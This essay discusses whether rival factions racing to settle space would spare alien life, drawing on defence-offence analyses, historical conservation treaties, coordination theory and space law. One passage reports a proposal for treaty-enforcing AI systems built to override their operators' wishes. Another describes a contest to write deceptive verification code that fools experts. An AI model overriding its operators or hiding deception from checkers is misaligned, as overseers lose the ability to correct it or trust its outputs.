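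Governments already face a version of this problem with satellites. In *Strategic Choice and the Orbital Security Dilemma*, the US Army officer Brad Townsend argues that states wrongly believe attackers have the advantage in orbit, and that this belief rules out workable ways of reassuring one another and intensifies the arms race. He recommends strong defences, but satellites are close together and easy to reach, so his conclusions may not apply to garrisons light years apart. His point about beliefs still applies, because the Takers could ignore a new Keeper garrison if they thought defenders had the advantage, but would see it as a threat and race harder to surround it if they thought attackers did.

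### Could a garrison hold the system?

Sandberg thinks nobody can profitably take a system, mainly because its holder could destroy the resources first. He makes an exception for invaders who want something other than resources.

This reasoning applies poorly to a garrison of Keepers, who are there to keep a planet alive and so could not believably threaten to destroy it. They could threaten to ruin the asteroids instead, but an invader who wanted the planet's metal might accept that. The defence Sandberg relies on is strongest for a holder who doesn't care what happens to the system.

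Other arguments that the defender has the advantage don't depend on such threats. In June 2026 Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, described Millidge's analysis of a war between two galaxies 2.5 million light years apart. Lasers would strike without warning, but by the time the light arrived, the view of the target used to aim them would be 5 million years old. Heavy projectiles could steer towards their targets, but at 90% of light speed they would give the defender up to 250,000 years of warning, and a small push would make them miss. Invading ships would have to brake, and their exhaust would be visible for thousands of years.

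Wiblin concludes that whoever settles a galaxy first probably keeps it, so a brief settlement phase permanently decides who owns what. The analysis assumes that both sides have reached the limits of known physics and that no unknown weapon exists. Defenders must also spread out and keep moving, because anything on a predictable path is easy to hit.

A living planet follows a predictable path and cannot move out of the way of an attack. Wiblin estimates that blowing the Earth apart would take about 10^32 joules, and that a laser system using all the stars in a galaxy would have a power of 10^35 watts. Such a system could destroy the Earth in about a thousandth of a second. Killing most life on the surface would take far less energy, since boiling away the oceans needs only about as much as the Sun gives off in ten seconds.

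Rival human factions might also be much closer to each other than two galaxies are. Wiblin says that the defender's advantage grows with distance, so it would be smaller between neighbouring stars. At 10 light years, a projectile flying at 90% of light speed gives at most 13 months of warning, and a laser hits its target when the attacker's view of it is 20 years old. The attacker could predict exactly where the planet would be by then, but a habitat that had changed its speed by one metre per second could be about 630,000 kilometres from its expected position. That is less than twice the distance to the Moon, though still a very large area to search with a narrow beam.

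Distance also affects how well a laser can focus. According to an anonymous critique, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, Millidge greatly underestimated how much a beam would spread between galaxies, though his main conclusion may survive. The standard formula for a beam's spread supports the objection. Infrared light from a mirror 5,000 kilometres wide in the Andromeda galaxy would cover a patch about 11 million kilometres across when it reached us, nearly a thousand times the width of the Earth. At 10 light years, a mirror 18 kilometres wide could put its whole beam on an Earth-sized planet. So lasers fired from nearby stars may be a serious danger to a living planet, but those fired from other galaxies may pose little threat.

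Takers might boil a planet's oceans to remove the Keepers' reason for holding the system, even though doing so would yield no metal. They could also threaten to do it unless the Keepers paid them. The garrison might survive such an attack by scattering, but the planet would be dead.

### How likely is a defender's advantage?

A comment on Carlsmith's talk is one of the few attempts to put a number on this. The commenter thought it perhaps 80% likely that space conflict favours the defender in most respects, and so estimated that leaving pure expanders unchecked would lose about 20% of the future's value on average. The commenter argued that things in space are far apart and reaching them quickly takes a lot of resources, so whoever gets to some resources first can defend them with a small fraction of those resources, unless an attacker uses far more.

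The same commenter raised two problems for this view. First, the most efficient large structures, such as swarms of collectors around a star, might be easy targets because they can't change course fast enough. To stay safe, factions would then have to give up the most productive way to use a star, even if nobody attacked. Second, some weapons might destroy a whole region. The commenter mentioned triggering a supernova, collapsing objects into black holes, and vacuum decay, which they thought was about 40% likely to be possible for agents in our universe.

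Another reader found it contradictory to believe in both vacuum decay and a defender's advantage. The commenter replied that the advantage meant only that the first to arrive can easily protect resources from others who want them. Vacuum decay gives nobody any resources, so it belongs in a separate category. That definition suits a contest over starlight and metal, but secure ownership isn't enough to protect alien life. A supernova within about 25 light years could destroy much of the ozone that shields the surface of a planet like ours, while a colony inside thick-walled habitats might survive. Microbes deep underground would probably survive too.

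The 80% is one person's rough guess, and others disagree strongly. *Colder Wars*, an essay that starts from the novel *Ender's Game*, argues that mutual deterrence would not work in outer space and that pre-emptive strikes are almost guaranteed. If so, a garrison would have to expect an attack from any neighbour that could reach it, and might feel forced to strike first. A faction that went out to protect alien life could therefore start a war that destroyed that life.

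Even if the 80% is correct, a living planet's chance of survival would be lower. Suppose the Keepers reach 70% of living planets first, guard all of them, and lose every one if attackers have the advantage. Then 80% of 70%, or 56%, survive on average. The Takers get the other 30% at the start, and a defender's advantage makes those losses harder to reverse because it protects the Takers' claims too.

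The Keepers might try to rescue these planets anyway. Sandberg makes an exception for invaders like them, who want something other than resources and would accept a loss in metal to save a biosphere. They might even have time, because dismantling an Earth-sized planet is slow and a neighbouring system might be only decades away. But the Takers would see a rescue fleet coming and could sterilise the planet long before it arrived.

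Buying the planet would probably work better. Wiblin notes that when one civilisation objects to what another is doing, negotiation or trade could often stop it using fewer resources than war would. A small shipment of material or some useful technology might be enough. But once the Keepers were known to pay for living planets, other factions would have a reason to seize such planets.

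## What does past competition for land and resources show?

People have often raced for land, furs and minerals while governments tried to set limits. Those limits did not hold in Spanish America after 1542 or in British North America after 1763. But rival states agreed on limits to fur sealing in the North Pacific and mining in Antarctica, and mostly kept to them. Four cases are not enough to estimate the odds that restraint would survive a race to settle space, but they help separate the effect of competition from other reasons restraint fails.

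### Spain's New Laws

Spanish conquerors in the Americas lived off encomiendas, royal grants of labour and tribute from a group of indigenous people. Reformers such as the friar Bartolomé de Las Casas denounced the abuses, and in November 1542 King Charles I issued the New Laws. He banned the enslavement of indigenous people, limited tribute, stopped new grants and ordered that existing ones revert to the Crown when their holders died.

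The encyclopedia entry *New Laws of 1542* describes how the last two rules led to a revolt in Peru. Peru's first viceroy, Blasco Núñez Vela, arrived in 1544 with orders to enforce the laws. According to *Viceroy Blasco Núñez Vela, encomenderos and expenses for the pacification of Peru*, he spent more than 80,000 pesos of royal money on an army that never fought, because people around him betrayed him and put him on a ship to Spain. He escaped, but the rebels defeated and executed him at Iñaquito in January 1546.

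In New Spain, which included most of today's Mexico, the viceroy Antonio de Mendoza chose not to enforce the contested rules and avoided a rebellion. In 1545, three years after banning the inheritance of grants, the Crown let holders pass them on for another generation. The inheritance ban failed both where a viceroy enforced it and where one didn't, though the ban on slavery stayed in the law.

This case is weak evidence about competition, because the grant holders were defending an income they already had and were fighting the Crown more than one another. Most of the people who wanted the restraint were in Spain, while those who would have lost income from it were in the Americas and armed.

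### The line of 1763

Competition played a larger part in the failure of Britain's limit on settlement in North America. According to NCpedia's *Dashed Hopes for the Frontier*, an alliance of native nations captured every British fort in the west except Fort Pitt and Detroit in 1763. That October, George III banned settlement west of the crest of the Appalachian Mountains. According to Virginia Places' *The Proclamation Line of 1763*, colonists had already accepted a similar limit in a 1758 treaty, and the line was meant to reduce conflict and its costs. The Crown mainly wanted to save money.

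Settlers, land companies and colonies wanted the same land. Our American Revolution's *The Proclamation Line* reports that thousands of settlers crossed the Proclamation Line, that attempts to remove them failed, and that companies kept pressing governors and the king's advisers for land grants. George Washington also speculated in land. In a 1767 letter that Jesse Greenspan quotes, he told his agent that the line was only "a temporary expedient to quiet the minds of the Indians". He wanted the agent to find good land before others could settle it.

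Washington and other Virginians also successfully lobbied the Crown to move the line, according to Mount Vernon's *Proclamation Line of 1763*. Britain moved it west in two treaties in 1768 and again in 1770. Each move started a new contest for land. Virginians and Pennsylvanians competed for the land that the 1768 treaties opened, and in 1774 Virginia's governor went to war to secure land in the Ohio country.

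Historians disagree about how many people violated the Proclamation Line. The Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia's *Proclamation Line of 1763* (2015) says that settlers ignored the line and moved into the Ohio valley. The West Virginia encyclopedia e-WV, which covers a smaller area, finds that settlers mostly obeyed while speculators claimed large tracts. It also notes that the two officials the Crown had assigned to enforce the line negotiated the 1768 treaties. If e-WV is right, lobbying did more than trespassing to end the restraint, at least in that region.

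In both the Spanish and British cases, a distant government imposed a limit on people who mostly didn't share its reasons. Both cases therefore support the worry about factions that never wanted restraint. They are weaker evidence about factions that want restraint but give it up for fear of losing, because neither case involved competitors of that kind.

### How a land race uses up the land

Several economists have called it inefficient to give land to whoever occupies it first. The reference article *Original Assignment of Private Property* cites Anderson and Hill's *The Race for Property Rights* (1990), among others.

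Suppose a plot will be worth $1,000 when a railway reaches it in 20 years, and anyone who farms it before then loses $100 a year. An owner with secure title would wait for the railway and gain $1,000. If the plot goes to the first settler, arriving a year before the railway is profitable, but someone else can claim the plot by arriving two years before. Competition pushes the date earlier until someone arrives ten years early and loses $1,000 to gain $1,000, which leaves no net gain even though the land is as good as before.

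A settler who would leave part of the plot alone because other people hunt there would get only $950 from it. That settler can afford to arrive only nine and a half years early, and loses the plot to someone who would use all of it. The 5% sacrifice is enough to lose the race, though a secure owner could easily make it and still have $950. The same happens on Hanson's frontier, where each colony has only just enough resources to replace itself.

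This depends on the settlers being alike. A hardier settler who loses only $60 a year can beat everyone else by arriving a little over ten years early. That settler spends a little over $600 and keeps almost $400, so they could leave the hunting ground alone and still win. *Endogenous First-Possession Property Rights in Open-Access Resources* reports that early models with identical users predicted a free-for-all would use up all the value, but later theory and observation found that some of it survives. The scrupulous settler's chances therefore depend on having some other advantage.

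Rivalry for territory also gave the United States a reason to encourage its settlers to race for land. It offered free farms to people who would live on them, and Jim Whitney, in notes for an economics course, cites a 1991 paper by Douglas Allen for the view that this helped the country secure its territory at the expense of Native Americans. Selling the land instead was difficult because squatters frightened off other bidders at auctions and bought it at the minimum price.

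A rule of first possession also requires deciding who counts as a possessor. *Original Assignment of Private Property* explains that, under John Locke's theory, Native Americans still lived in a state of nature, so colonists could claim their land as if nobody owned it. Factions that agreed to respect one another's claims to star systems might likewise treat any system inhabited only by microbes as unowned.

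### Four governments and the fur seals

Northern fur seals spend much of the year at sea and come ashore to breed, most of them on Alaska's Pribilof Islands. The naturalist Henry Wood Elliott estimated the herd there at about four million in 1872, according to *North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty of 1911*, from the US ocean agency NOAA. NOAA's fisheries service, NMFS, gives a figure of over three million for that time.

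The rush began after the United States bought Alaska in 1867. Several companies killed as many as 329,000 seals in two seasons, and in 1870 the government gave one company the sole right to hunt on the islands. The others began hunting at sea, where nobody owned the herd. By the 1890s, Canadian and other crews were killing more than 42,000 seals a year in the Bering Sea, mostly nursing mothers, whose pups on shore usually died too. AFSC, the Alaska research centre of the fisheries service, estimates that 216,000 seals were left in 1912, about a twentieth of Elliott's figure.

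Governments had tried for two decades to stop the killing of fur seals at sea. The United States arrested Canadian crews, which led to an international arbitration in 1893, but the arbitration failed to save the seals, according to *The Bering Sea Fur Seal Arbitration* (2024). In 1897 the United States, Japan and Russia signed a treaty that needed Britain's consent. Britain, which spoke for Canada, refused, according to the International Environmental Agreements Database's *Convention for the preservation of the fur seal and sea otter*.

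In 1896 a committee of the US House of Representatives backed a plan to kill every seal on the islands and sell the skins if the president couldn't get an agreement. The US wanted the herd to survive more than any other country did, but it was considering destroying the herd because foreign ships were going to take it anyway. Of these cases, this one comes closest to what people fear in space, that restrained factions would start behaving like their rivals, but Congress didn't go through with the plan.

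In July 1911, the four governments signed the *Convention Respecting Measures for the Preservation and Protection of the Fur Seals*.

- Nobody from the four countries could hunt fur seals at sea in the North Pacific north of 30° latitude, apart from indigenous people hunting from canoes by traditional methods.
- Any of the four navies could seize an offending ship outside another party's territorial waters, but the ship's own country would try the crew.
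- Ships hunting seals at sea could not use the four countries' ports, and traders could not import skins without an official mark.
- The United States and Russia would each give 15% of the skins they took on land to Canada and 15% to Japan. Japan would give 10% of its own to each of the other three.
- The United States would pay Britain and Japan $200,000 each in advance, and usually $10,000 a year each if it stopped the killing to let the herd recover.

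Canada and Japan therefore gained from a larger herd without sending out any ships. Congress halted commercial killing on the islands until 1917, after which the government took mainly young males. The annual catch rose from 15,862 in 1923 to 95,016 in 1941. A 15% share of the 1941 catch would have been about 14,000 skins. By the 1950s the herd had recovered to 2.0–2.2 million, roughly ten times its size in 1912.

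The convention lapsed in 1941, and the United States, Canada, Japan and the Soviet Union signed a successor in 1957. Managers expected a smaller herd to produce more young, so sealers killed about 315,000 females on land between 1956 and 1968. The countries kept their agreement, but the herd shrank and did not respond as managers expected. NMFS's latest estimate is 626,818 animals. The causes of the long decline are still uncertain, though commercial fishing is a suspected one.

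The agreement also protected only what its parties cared about, which was a supply of seals to kill. The United States killed more than seven million during its time on the islands. Russia and then the United States forced the indigenous Unangax̂ to do the killing. The Unangax̂ were not a party to the convention, and the US government controlled their lives on the islands into the 1960s.

### Antarctica before anyone could mine it

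Seven countries claim parts of Antarctica, and some of the claims overlap. In 1959, during the Cold War, twelve states including the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Antarctic Treaty, which freezes the claims and reserves the continent for peaceful use. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan (2026) counts 58 parties today. Only 29 of them can make decisions, which they do by consensus.

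Nobody was mining Antarctica when the Antarctic Treaty parties negotiated a convention in 1988 that would have allowed mining under strict rules. Australia and France then refused to join it, and it never came into force. In 1991 the parties signed the Madrid Protocol, which bans any mineral activity other than scientific research. Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol* explains that the ban has no end date, though many people think it expires in 2048. Until then, lifting it requires unanimity among the states that make decisions. After that, a three-quarters majority could adopt a change, but *The Antarctic Treaty*, by the conservation coalition ASOC, notes that all 26 states that originally took part in decisions would still have to accept it.

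In 2016 the 29 states with decision-making power under the Antarctic Treaty unanimously reaffirmed the ban on mining in Antarctica, as Maritime Professional's *ATCM Reaffirm Commitment to Ban on Mining in Antarctic* (2016) reported. There is still no mining there, but Russia may be preparing for it. Daily Maverick's *Drunk Bond villain, no passport* (2026) alleges that a Russian survey ship looked for oil and gas off Antarctica in 2024–25 while its tracking signal placed it in the Baltic. Russia reported seismic work by the ship in two areas of the Southern Ocean that season and called it scientific research. Scientists and oil prospectors use the same instruments, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the survey broke the ban.

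The same consensus rule has made it hard to protect anything new. A small minority of parties stopped the May 2026 meeting from giving emperor penguins special protection (ASOC, *ATCM 2026*, 2026). A separate commission decides on marine reserves, also by consensus, and November 2026 was the tenth year in a row without a new one (Heath, *CCAMLR fails to establish a new marine protected area in Antarctica*, 2026). China and Russia had been blocking new reserves for a decade, though China now seems ready to propose its own (Walters, *China’s Antarctic marine protected area has a Soviet name*, 2026).

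Fishing fleets already work in those waters, which may explain much of the difference. States gave up mining when none was earning anything from it, but they find it much harder to close fishing grounds. The political climate has also worsened since 1991. In *The 2026 Deadlock Over Consultative Status Under the Antarctic Treaty*, Ferrada (2026) argues that the treaty system is less insulated from outside conflicts than its diplomatic language suggests. In 2026 the parties considered giving Belarus, Canada and Türkiye a vote and approved none of them. A consensus rule preserves both the good and the bad in whatever the parties agreed first.

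### What separated the cases

| | New Laws | Line of 1763 | Fur seals | Antarctic mining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **When the limit came** | After the conquest | During the rush | After the rush had killed most of the herd | Before any rush |
| **Who had to comply** | Settlers across Spanish America | Thousands of settlers, several companies and colonies | Four governments and their crews | 26 deciding states in 1991, 29 now |
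| **Could breaches be seen and punished?** | Seen, but punishment failed | Seen, but rarely punished | Yes, at sea and in port | Partly seen, with no agreed penalty |
| **Value of the prize at the time** | High | High | Low, but high if the herd recovered | Nothing yet |
| **Result** | Crown dropped the inheritance rule after 3 years | Britain moved the line after 5 years | Herd grew about tenfold | No mining in 35 years |

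The fur seal treaty benefited from having few parties. *International environmental agreements reconsidered*, a study by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, concludes that a few countries sharing a resource can deter each other from cheating, but that this is much harder for large groups. It notes that a party could respond to cheating by ending the treaty and bringing back the free-for-all, which would hurt everyone. It also quotes the scholar Caldwell's judgement that, apart from the fur seal treaty, no conservation agreement negotiated before 1970 had plausibly made much difference.

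Antarctica had more parties, so the number of parties can't be the whole explanation. Under FAO's theory, large groups can make strong agreements when cooperation changes little, because each member would have done nearly the same thing alone. One example it gives is the 1987 agreement to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, from which the United States expected to gain even if no one else joined. The mining ban is probably another such agreement. An agreement to spare alien life might be one too, if sparing a living planet takes only a few millionths of a colony's resources. A rule that closed a wide region around each living world would be more like closing a fishing ground.

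The timing of an agreement also matters more for alien life than it did for seals. The four governments could wait until most of the herd was gone because the remaining seals could breed. Once a faction has dismantled a living planet, an agreement can protect only other planets. Giving something up is also much easier before anyone depends on it, as the encomienda holders' reaction shows. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, like the mining ban, came before any rush.

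### Why space could be harder, and why it could be easier

The native peoples of North America had some protection because they could fight and bargain. Britain barred colonists from settling west of the Appalachians in 1763, just after losing most of its western forts. It later moved that boundary by buying land from the Iroquois and Cherokee, although other nations lived and hunted on some of what the Iroquois sold. Alien microbes could neither fight nor bargain, and a civilisation that had never left its planet could do little against a spacecraft sent to settle its system. The fur seals of the North Pacific were also defenceless, but they survived because all four governments involved in hunting them wanted live seals. Alien life would need human factions that want it alive for some reason other than hunting.

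Spain could also still reach its settlers. Its envoy Pedro de la Gasca captured Gonzalo Pizarro in April 1548, a little over two years after the viceroy's death, and restored royal control of Peru, but the king did not bring back the inheritance rule. If a government that could defeat rebellious settlers still found it easier to let them keep what they had, one that needed 440 years to respond would probably do no better. The fur seal convention relied on even closer control, since crews had to return to port and sell their skins. Settlers who build new seeds from the metal they mine don't need a buyer, so closing markets to them wouldn't stop them.

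The New Laws failed because settlers disobeyed the king. A faction settling space would not face that kind of revolt if its seeds carried intent-aligned AI that faithfully followed its instructions. Its main worry would be rivals who had given their seeds different instructions.

Settlers in space would also want different things. Spanish settlers wanted the labour of indigenous people, and British colonists wanted the land that native nations lived on. Neither had an equally good substitute nearby. A hurried space colony would usually do better to mine asteroids than a living planet, so it would gain much less by breaking its rule to spare alien life. This is a reason to expect more restraint in space than in the Americas, at least from factions that care about alien life at all.

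None of the agreements has lasted nearly as long as a settlement race might. The fur seal convention ran for 30 years, and the Antarctic Treaty has lasted 67. Seeds crossing the galaxy in short hops would take hundreds of thousands of years. But if factions could launch seeds directly at distant galaxies within a few decades, as Armstrong and Sandberg think possible, an agreement on the seeds' instructions might have to last only until the final launch.

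## Could the factions agree on limits before anyone leaves?

In his 2008 chapter, Hanson argues that the character of the frontier depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during one "crucial era", which begins when groups first become able to compete to settle other stars. While the economy around the Sun is still growing or innovating quickly, a richer and better-equipped fleet can follow and overrun any group that leaves in defiance of the rest. As growth at home slows, later fleets are no longer much better than earlier ones, and the deserters keep their lead. Hanson thinks that once enough colonists with different aims are far enough ahead, nobody at home can influence them with threats or rewards.

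Hanson doesn't predict whether our descendants will coordinate in time. People already coordinate on a far larger scale than other animals, through markets and governments, but no strong world government limits how countries compete. Hanson's assumptions include a failure to coordinate, and he estimated at least a 5% chance that all of them would fit at least 5% of our descendants. That estimate is consistent with a good chance that an agreement would succeed.

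### How long the factions can afford to talk

Sandberg worked out when a later ship beats an earlier one. If the first leaves at speed v₁ and the second leaves d years later at a higher speed v₂, the second arrives first on a journey of length L whenever

L × (1/v₁ − 1/v₂) > d

Suppose a group sneaks away at half the speed of light, and 20 years later the others send seeds at 80%. The pursuers arrive first at every system more than about 27 light years away. If ships had nearly stopped improving and the two speeds were 98% and 99%, they would arrive first only beyond about 1,900 light years. At equal speeds they would never catch up.

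By the same formula, a faction with distant targets loses little by waiting. Near light speed, a speed gain of one part in 100,000 makes up for a year's delay on a journey the width of the galaxy, and one part in a billion is enough over a billion light years. So while ships improve by at least that much each year, factions can spend years negotiating about distant galaxies without falling behind a rival that leaves first. Once ships stop improving, a faction that leaves gains a year's lead for every year the others keep talking, and the factions still at home can no longer overtake a cheat.

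Even then, we would lose very little from a pause that everyone observed. The expansion of the universe shrinks the radius of the region we can reach, now roughly 16 billion light years, by about one light year every year. The region therefore loses about one part in five billion of its volume each year, and a pause of a thousand years would give up about one part in five million. Expanding civilisations, if there are any, would gain a similarly thin layer of space. When asked, Carlsmith agreed that a civilisation that limited its own competitiveness would lose to a fully grown one, though he doubts that any are within reach. A temporary pause doesn't carry the same risk, because the civilisation can compete at full strength afterwards.

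### What a faction gains by signing

In the contest model described earlier, ten equal rivals together spend 90% of a prize's value fighting over it. Each wins 10% on average but spends 9%, for a net gain of 1%. If they agreed to divide the prize instead, each would keep 10%. If they also agreed to leave alone every system with life, and one system in a hundred had life, each would still keep 9.9%. Even a faction that cared nothing for alien life would therefore do much better under the agreement than in the race.

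The incentive to agree on limits depends on the race being wasteful. If ships soon reach a practical speed limit and spending more resources gains nothing, the race wastes little and the factions save little by calling it off. Sandberg doubts that settlement must waste a significant share of resources, but he warns that factions that part without good ground rules could still fight or use up resources too early. He cites an estimate that energy could be worth up to 10³⁰ times as much to a civilisation that saved it for the distant future.

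Uncertainty about who would win gives the factions another reason to agree on limits. In Sandberg's model, a side with 55% of the resources can reach every system first. Before anyone knows which side that will be, most people would rather have half the galaxy for certain than an even chance of all or nothing. The philosopher William MacAskill makes the same point about rival countries in *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. He writes that having 80% of a very large pie is much better than an 80% chance of having all of it and a 20% chance of nothing.

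This motive disappears once one side knows it is ahead. It also doesn't apply to a faction that values its billionth star system as much as its first, such as one that wants to create as many happy people as possible. That faction's only reason to agree to limits would be to avoid the waste.

Ending the wasteful race would remove the fear of falling behind, so factions that prefer to spare alien life could do so. It would not by itself protect alien life from the others, which could divide the galaxy peacefully and then mine its living planets. Those factions would need a rule or a payment to spare it.

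### Who would rather leave early

A weaker group that would lose an open race later has the most to gain from the early, secret launch that Sandberg describes. In the example above, the group that left 20 years early would be first to reach all of the about 190 systems within 27 light years. It would decide what happened to any life in those systems, which are the ones astronomers on Earth can study best.

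The other factions could weaken a group's temptation to launch in secret by guaranteeing it a share of the galaxy. Suppose a secret launch would win the group 10% of the galaxy if it worked, but there is an even chance that others would discover and stop it. The attempt is worth 5% on average, so the group would do better to accept a guaranteed 6%.

A faction's chances of hiding a launch depend on how much industry there is in space. Launching the lightest seed in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan would take about as much energy as humanity now uses in a day and a half, which would be hard to conceal today. A faction that collected a millionth of the Sun's light would gather that much in under a hundredth of a second. Inspectors could therefore check a ban on launches most easily before anyone built large collectors. After that, they would have to watch the collectors and launchers.

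People who want to think first are also at a disadvantage in a race to launch, but they could reduce it by launching their seeds now and radioing their decision later. A faction that hasn't decided whether microbes matter could do this because a radio message travels faster than a seed. If the seed flies at half the speed of light to a planet 100 light years away, the faction has a century after launch to decide. At 99% of light speed it has one year. For a galaxy a billion light years away, even the faster seed leaves it about ten million years. Launching early therefore leaves the least time to decide when the targets are near and the ships are fast. A seed that accepts late orders would also obey whoever controlled the transmitter by then, who might not be the people who launched it.

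Pure expanders would gain nothing from a general slowdown, and Carlsmith thinks they would also welcome an arms race, because they would be glad to build the weapons. A weak expander faction might still sign an agreement, because an open race could leave it with nothing, while a guaranteed territory would give it room to grow. It might also leave a particular planet alone in return for metal or energy that let it grow faster elsewhere. But it would expand beyond its territory as soon as it was strong enough. The other factions would have to prevent anyone from creating such a group, or keep it too small to matter, and either would require considerable power over other people.

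### What the agreement could contain

The factions could agree that nobody touches a living world. This rule requires the least of them, because no faction falls behind if all of them obey. They would also need to agree on one definition of life and one size for the buffer around living worlds. Otherwise, factions with the narrowest definition and the smallest buffer would gain the most.

The factions could also divide the galaxy, with each making the rules in its own territory. Hanson expects that a long race might favour a similar arrangement anyway. Groups of related colonists who kept outsiders away, and never sent two seeds to the same system, would waste fewer seeds than groups whose members competed with each other. But life in an unrestrained faction's territory would have no protection.

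A careful map could avoid much of that loss. Suppose two factions are each entitled to half the systems, and one system in a hundred has life. The half given to the faction that wants to spare alien life could include every system with life, and 49 of every 50 systems it received would still be lifeless. The other faction would get just as many systems, all free to use. Both would have to know where the life was before they drew the map, so undetected microbes under ice could end up in the half of the faction that wouldn't spare them.

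The factions that care about alien life might instead pay the others to spare it, as the fur seal treaty paid countries to keep their crews at home. If they paid before departure rather than buying planets later, no faction could yet have seized a living planet to hold for ransom. The payment could be launch equipment, technology or a larger territory. But the buyers would get only a promise, and the sellers might be thousands of light years away when they had to keep it.

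A simpler proposal is a pause on launches, under which nobody sends a seed until the factions have agreed on the other terms. It protects life everywhere while it lasts and gives people time to decide what they think about microbes. But factions might spend the pause building launchers and start racing the moment it ended. A pause therefore needs either limits on preparation or an agreed deadline for dividing the territories.

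### Why rational factions might still fail

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition pushes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. A compromise that leaves everyone partly dissatisfied doesn't count, since the parties chose it. One of his examples is a settlement race like the one Hanson describes, in which settlers gradually lose every aim except expansion.

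Assadi names three things that could prevent such a future. A world government could ban practices that win competitions but that people don't want. Independent groups could coordinate strongly enough to do the same. Or defence could be so much easier than attack that each group could ignore its rivals. The third would protect the restrained factions' way of life but not the living worlds that the others had already claimed.

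He turns this into a way to estimate the danger. Someone might put the chance of no world government at 70%, the chance that strong coordination would then be missing too at 60%, and the chance that defence would then have no strong advantage at 50%. Multiplying these gives a 21% chance that all three safeguards are absent. Assadi doesn't argue for any particular figure, and he treats the result as a lower bound on the danger only for people who think an evolutionary future is inevitable without those safeguards. Direct launches to other galaxies weaken that view, since they might finish the race in three generations, before competition had changed anyone's aims much.

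For the second safeguard, he discusses two obstacles that can stop even rational parties from striking a bargain that would benefit them all. Each side may know things about its own strength or determination that it can't reveal safely or convincingly. For example, a faction that proved it could detect secret launches might show its rivals how to evade detection. Each side may also doubt that a rival made stronger by the deal will keep its word.

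Assadi describes several remedies for the second obstacle. Jon Hovi and colleagues proposed that countries joining a climate treaty deposit large sums in advance and lose them if they break it. Factions could do the same with launch equipment, which would deter cheating while they were still at home and would feel the loss. Bostrom and Carl Shulman suggested that rivals jointly build "treaty bots", robots designed to enforce an agreement without taking orders from either side.

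But one side may sabotage the shared machine. Entrants in a 2015 programming contest were asked to imagine two countries checking each other's nuclear warheads with a program that compared each object with a real warhead and answered only yes or no. They had to write code that cheated but looked honest to experts, and the winner's version accepted objects containing very little nuclear material. Assadi notes that a stricter programming language might have blocked this trick, but not every kind of deception.

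Some writers expect advanced AI systems to overcome both obstacles by showing one another their code. Assadi doubts this, arguing that if these systems resemble today's, their inner workings may be as hard for them to read as our brains are for us.

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), also by MacAskill, is more hopeful about treaties between countries. Under its proposal, two countries would design all their military and police AI systems to uphold the treaty, and each would verify the other's systems. Verification would require reading an AI's aims from its internal workings, which MacAskill thinks is possible at least in principle. An intent-aligned AI, which does what its operators want, would help them break the treaty once they wanted to, so the systems that enforce it would have to put the treaty above their operators' wishes.

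Some groups keep to agreed limits without an outside authority. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, were at risk of overfishing their waters. They limited the number of licences and divided the sea into numbered spots. Each licensed fisher drew a starting spot by lot and moved along one place each day, so over the year everyone had a turn at the good ones. The fishers policed this themselves. Factions could draw lots for territory too, but unlike the fishers, they might not see one another every day or expect to meet again the next year.

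### One authority over everyone

The surest way to keep an agreement would be a singleton, meaning a single highest authority. This could be a state, or a treaty whose worldwide rules were reliably self-enforcing. A singleton could forbid launches, fix the instructions in every seed and stop anyone from raising a pure expander.

The historical evidence is mixed on whether a world government is likely. Assadi points out that life and human societies have tended to organise at ever larger scales, from single cells to animals and from small bands to superpowers. But no state has ever ruled the whole world. He also notes that even a world government that lasted a million years could then break up, leaving most of the future to competition.

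To protect alien life, a single authority might only have to last until the seeds' instructions were settled. But its decision, including any mistakes, would apply everywhere. Suppose there is an even chance that it would protect microbes. It would then spare either every world that has only microbes or none of them. If ten factions instead decided independently with the same odds, and each could keep the others out of its territory, the chance that none would protect microbes is about one in a thousand. The average number of worlds saved is the same in both cases. Someone who mainly wants a second kind of life to survive somewhere should prefer the ten factions, unless competition makes them much less likely to choose restraint.

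Carlsmith worries more broadly that using central control to stop the relevant kinds of competition could mean limits on settlement, population growth, technology and military power, enforced against people who had not yet done any harm. He compares this to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. He says people who ask for more control tend to picture the ideal version but may get one that is incompetent, stagnant or tyrannical. A central authority would also have to control its internal conflicts and changes in its own values for a very long time.

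He still concludes that the best futures would probably require considerable control over competition, at least when it involves pure expanders. Assadi is warier of a single authority and suggests that promoting coordination among several powers may be a better aim than promoting world government. He quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who argued that a worldwide totalitarian state could be unusually stable because there would be no freer country to compare it with, and its rulers could stagnate without falling behind anyone.

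The risk of tyranny is a reason to keep the agreement narrow. A body that could inspect only launchers and seed instructions would have far less scope for tyranny than one that governed everything, but it would also be easier to evade.

### What the law allows in 2026

The closest existing agreement is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Under Article II, no state may appropriate outer space or any celestial body "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means". The treaty has no outer boundary, so in principle it covers other stars too. It also makes each state responsible for what its companies do in space, and lets any state withdraw with a year's notice.

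Article II would not protect alien life even if everyone obeyed it. It forbids claiming a planet but does not clearly forbid landing there and taking material. A faction that occupied a system to guard its living planet might break the article, while one that mined the planet without claiming it might not. Article IX requires states to avoid "harmful contamination" of other worlds when exploring them, and space agencies sterilise some spacecraft for this reason. The international guidelines the agencies follow mainly protect the search for life, so they don't settle whether anyone may destroy life after scientists have found and studied it.

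Several countries have passed laws that let companies own what they extract in space. A US law of 2015 lets American citizens own and sell resources they obtain from asteroids and elsewhere in space, but disclaims any national sovereignty over the places themselves. Luxembourg followed in 2017, the United Arab Emirates in 2019 and Japan in 2021. The US law defines a space resource as "abiotic", or non-living. It therefore gives a company no right to alien microbes, but the company could own the water the microbes had been living in.

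The Artemis Accords, which the United States and seven other countries signed in 2020, also hold that extracting resources is not in itself appropriation. They are not legally binding. The forum thread *Astropolitics* gives 61 signatories in January 2026, but China and Russia were not among them. The Accords cover the Moon, Mars, comets and asteroids, and include a commitment to preserve historic human landing sites, but they have no comparable section on alien life. The Moon Agreement of 1979 is stricter about resources, but it applies only within the solar system, and fewer than 20 states have joined.

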